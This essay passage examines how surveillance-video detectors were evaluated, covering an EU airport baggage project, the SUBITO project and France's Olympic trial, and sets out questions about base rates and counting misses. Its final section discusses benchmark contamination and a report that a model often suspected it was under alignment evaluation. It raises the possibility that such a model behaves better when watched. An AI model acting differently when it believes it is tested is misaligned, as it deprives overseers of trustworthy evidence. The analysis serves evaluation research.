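The project's coordinators worked for a consultancy and had joined partly because they hoped to take the technology to market. After the live test and the failures in the deletion log, they could hardly sell it on its performance. Instead they spent many weeks on an "Exploitation Report" for potential investors, which Neyland describes in his last chapter.

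The report contained many market figures but nothing on how often the software was right. The coordinators used purchased industry studies and online sources to calculate that the market for analysing surveillance video would grow by 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016, to about 2.4 times its original size. They put governments at 17.59% of the video surveillance market and transport firms at 11%. They expected transport firms to care about privacy, although Neyland noticed that the project's own transport partners seemed to be losing interest in it. They also argued that automatic deletion would cut storage costs and help customers comply with data protection law.

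This omission is partly defensible because investors in a research prototype are paying for what it may become, and the computer scientists expected to keep developing their algorithms after the project ended. But the coordinators also listed 44 competitors and presented their products as inferior, which is a claim about performance. Neyland does not report whether anyone invested.

The EU's public record is less one-sided. The final summary on CORDIS describes the system as making "an automatic, accurate and reliable determination" of what matters for security and presents its "novel algorithms" as an achievement. But it also mentions problems during the project and lists efficacy among ten potential ethical impacts.

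The summary also describes a way of deleting video that may have avoided the failures Neyland recorded. The system would store video on two drives in turn, for 24 hours each. It would copy the relevant frames to a third drive, then wipe the entire drive that was not in use. This method does not depend on a list of files, so it should leave no orphan frames, but the summary gives no test results.

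In its boldest claim, the summary describes the new system as "eliminating" the influence of operators' prejudices. Studies of control rooms had found that operators watch some minorities more closely than other people. The summary cites no test of this claim, and operators would still have decided which alerts to keep.

CORDIS's *Enhancing security and privacy of surveillance cameras*, a shorter article for general readers, repeats the claim of accuracy and adds that the project validated its solutions "in real-life scenarios", but leaves out the problems.

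The operators' experience should have been included in the 82-page report on user organisations that McCarthy and colleagues completed in February 2014, a month before the project ended. According to the final summary, researchers interviewed airport and railway staff before the live testing and collected their feedback after later demonstrations. The summary does not include that feedback, so someone who read only the summary would not know that the operators had been given a count of 2,654 alerts. The omission does not show that the project hid the result from the EU, which received much longer reports.

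### Recorded footage in another baggage project

SUBITO, a 34-month EU-funded project to detect unattended baggage and find its owner, also used recorded video for its final demonstration. According to its final report on CORDIS, the team ran the finished system on pre-recorded scenarios. The project's brief was to demonstrate the system at a user's site with existing cameras. The team had concluded that security staff would adopt such a system only if it detected almost 100% of suspicious bags with few false alarms.

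However, SUBITO's team had defined its scenarios at the start, while working out what the system had to do. Some scenarios had the owner stay near the bag, and in these the software was supposed to raise no alarm. The airport project's idealised recordings lacked the safeguard of scenarios defined in advance, because the team planned to choose footage after learning what the software could handle.

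### France's trial around the 2024 Olympics

These problems seem to have persisted beyond the early software. A decade later, France tested similar systems in stations, in the Paris metro and on the streets, and an official committee published the results.

A law of May 2023 allowed the trial, at first until March 2025. The operators had good reason to be interested, since the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) gives the results for several kinds of event, including abandoned objects.

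During the Olympics, SNCF's software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, and 168 of them (62%) were false. In 94 cases it mistook station furniture for an abandoned object, and in 35 it reacted to things like reflections, puddles and light. Another 81 alerts were technically correct but concerned cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 alerts, about 8%, relevant. The Paris transport operator RATP had 193 alerts, of which 151 were false and only two were operationally useful.

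Many of the errors would have been familiar to the airport team. The software mistook benches, shadows and people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. It sometimes failed to detect an owner whose clothes were similar in colour to the floor or wall. It also missed abandoned bags when someone other than the owner stood next to them, because it could not tell one person from another. It usually classified bags correctly when the area around them was completely empty, which is uncommon in a station.

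There had been some progress. SNCF's 56-day trial produced 629 alerts for abandoned objects, or about 11 a day, compared with 442 an hour in the airport's live test. The sites, cameras and settings were different, so this is a poor measure of how much the technology improved, but staff can check 11 alerts a day. Intrusion into forbidden areas was easier to detect, with 660 correct alerts and 233 false ones. Results were much worse at the Cannes film festival, where software from a different company raised 37,194 alerts of all kinds. The municipal police checked 25,639 of them and did not need to send an officer to any.

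A system's overall accuracy can be high even if one of its detectors is weak. More than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but 714 of those alerts were for intrusions. SNCF also reported 100% precision for detecting dense crowds, based on five alerts. Software whose alerts were right only 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in 20.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns missed events. To count them, someone has to watch the same video as the software and note what it fails to report. The committee asked several times for such checks on samples, but only some operators did them, and only occasionally. SNCF searched its incident records and found no relevant event on the cameras in question. The Paris police did no such checks of their own. At one Olympic site, the software correctly reported two police patrols entering a restricted zone, but nobody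 checked whether there had been others until the committee asked. The police then found that there had been none.

A low number of false alerts is hard to interpret without a count of misses. RATP set its software to report only very fast crowd movements and received no such alerts during the Olympics. Cannes later raised its alert thresholds and chose better-placed cameras, and its staff found the results much more useful. Choosing good cameras is sensible if the system will run only on those cameras. But the improvement does not show how well the software would work elsewhere in the town, or whether the higher thresholds made it miss more incidents.

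The Comité d'évaluation also found that results in real use differed from those in the laboratory tests held before the government awarded the contract. Weather, light, crowds and camera position all affected the results. SNCF's software performed poorly at the Gare du Nord partly because staff had added furniture for the Games after the system was set up.

A summary of a 2025 inquiry by the Sénat describes the French trial's results as too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The inquiry saw grounds for an extension because all the users had praised the technology and the committee had found no infringement of civil liberties in how the trial was designed or run. Parliament extended the trial to 2027 and then, in July 2026, to the end of 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the new law on 14 August, as RTL reported in *Une "intransigeance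 avec la délinquance"* (2026).

The new law also extends the trial beyond sporting, recreational and cultural events to other events, such as international summits, and to public places that the interior minister considers especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. In the text that the Sénat adopted, permission for a place at permanent risk can last as long as the permission for its cameras. The government says in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) that more varied and frequent use will provide more lessons for the final evaluation. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net, in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), sees a strategy of small steps towards permanent surveillance and asks whether the evaluation committee will continue at all.

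The government has a point, because a few weeks around the Olympics were too short to settle much. But another four years will not show how many abandoned bags the software misses unless somebody counts them, and the trial could easily run until 2030 without anyone doing so.

### Questions to ask about a test

Neyland does not offer a method for evaluating AI systems. The following questions are inferences from his case and the French one:

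- Who chose the inputs, and did they already know how the system would respond?
- Did anyone leave out failed runs? If software detects a bag in only one attempt out of five, a team that films ten attempts still has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show.
- How common is the event in ordinary use? Statisticians call this the base rate.
- Did anyone count the misses?
- Who saw the results from ordinary use, and could they do anything about them?

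The base rate is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a detector reports 95% of abandoned bags and wrongly reports 1% of everything else. In a test with 100 abandoned bags and 100 other objects, it raises about 96 alerts, and 95 of them are correct. In a terminal where it examines 20,000 objects, of which six are abandoned bags, it raises about 206 alerts, and about 200 are false. Its error rates are the same, but it has far more chances to make a mistake in the terminal than it would with a single bag in a quiet corner.

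Counting misses often requires staging incidents, because real abandoned bags are rare and nobody knows in advance where they will be. The French committee wanted staff to leave objects, simulate fires and walk into forbidden areas to find out how often the software missed them. The airport team did something similar with its own bag, but it was looking for a place where detection worked.

Suppose staff leave ten bags at randomly chosen times and places, and the software reports all ten. A detector that normally finds fewer than 74% of bags would do this less than one time in 20, so the result is quite good evidence that the software normally finds at least that share. A single rehearsed success doesn't provide enough information to estimate the detection rate in this way.

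### Benchmarks and models that suspect a test

These questions also apply to current AI models, though that inference goes further beyond Neyland's case. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that this well-known coding benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

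When a model has seen a problem before, solving it doesn't show how the model would do with something new, just as the airport software's success with a rehearsed bag didn't. Unlike the rehearsal, this can happen by accident, because models train on enormous amounts of text that may include benchmark problems. Their developers may be as unaware of the selection as Neyland was when he showed his recordings to the ethics experts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, so a score affected by both faults could be too high or too low.

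A newer problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If the model behaved better as a result, which this finding does not show, its good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

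The comparison with the airport fails at this point, because Neyland's software could not tell a funders' visit from any other afternoon. People did all the staging, so a fairly simple remedy was to run the software on an ordinary day and count its mistakes. This works less well for a model that can recognise a test, because even representative tasks may contain clues that give the test away. Evaluators may have to rely more on records of what a model did in real use, if they can get them.

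Staged tests still have advantages. A team can place a bag on a plain floor with nobody nearby and check whether the software can separate the bag from its background at all, without interference from crowds or changing light. If the software fails there, it will almost certainly fail in a busy terminal, so a failure in easy conditions is much more informative than a success.

Tests can also stop a product, as when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of those tests, but a company has little reason to invent a failure that delays its own product.

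The live test at the airport failed at least as clearly, but Neyland mentions no result that would have led the team to cancel its demonstration to the funders.
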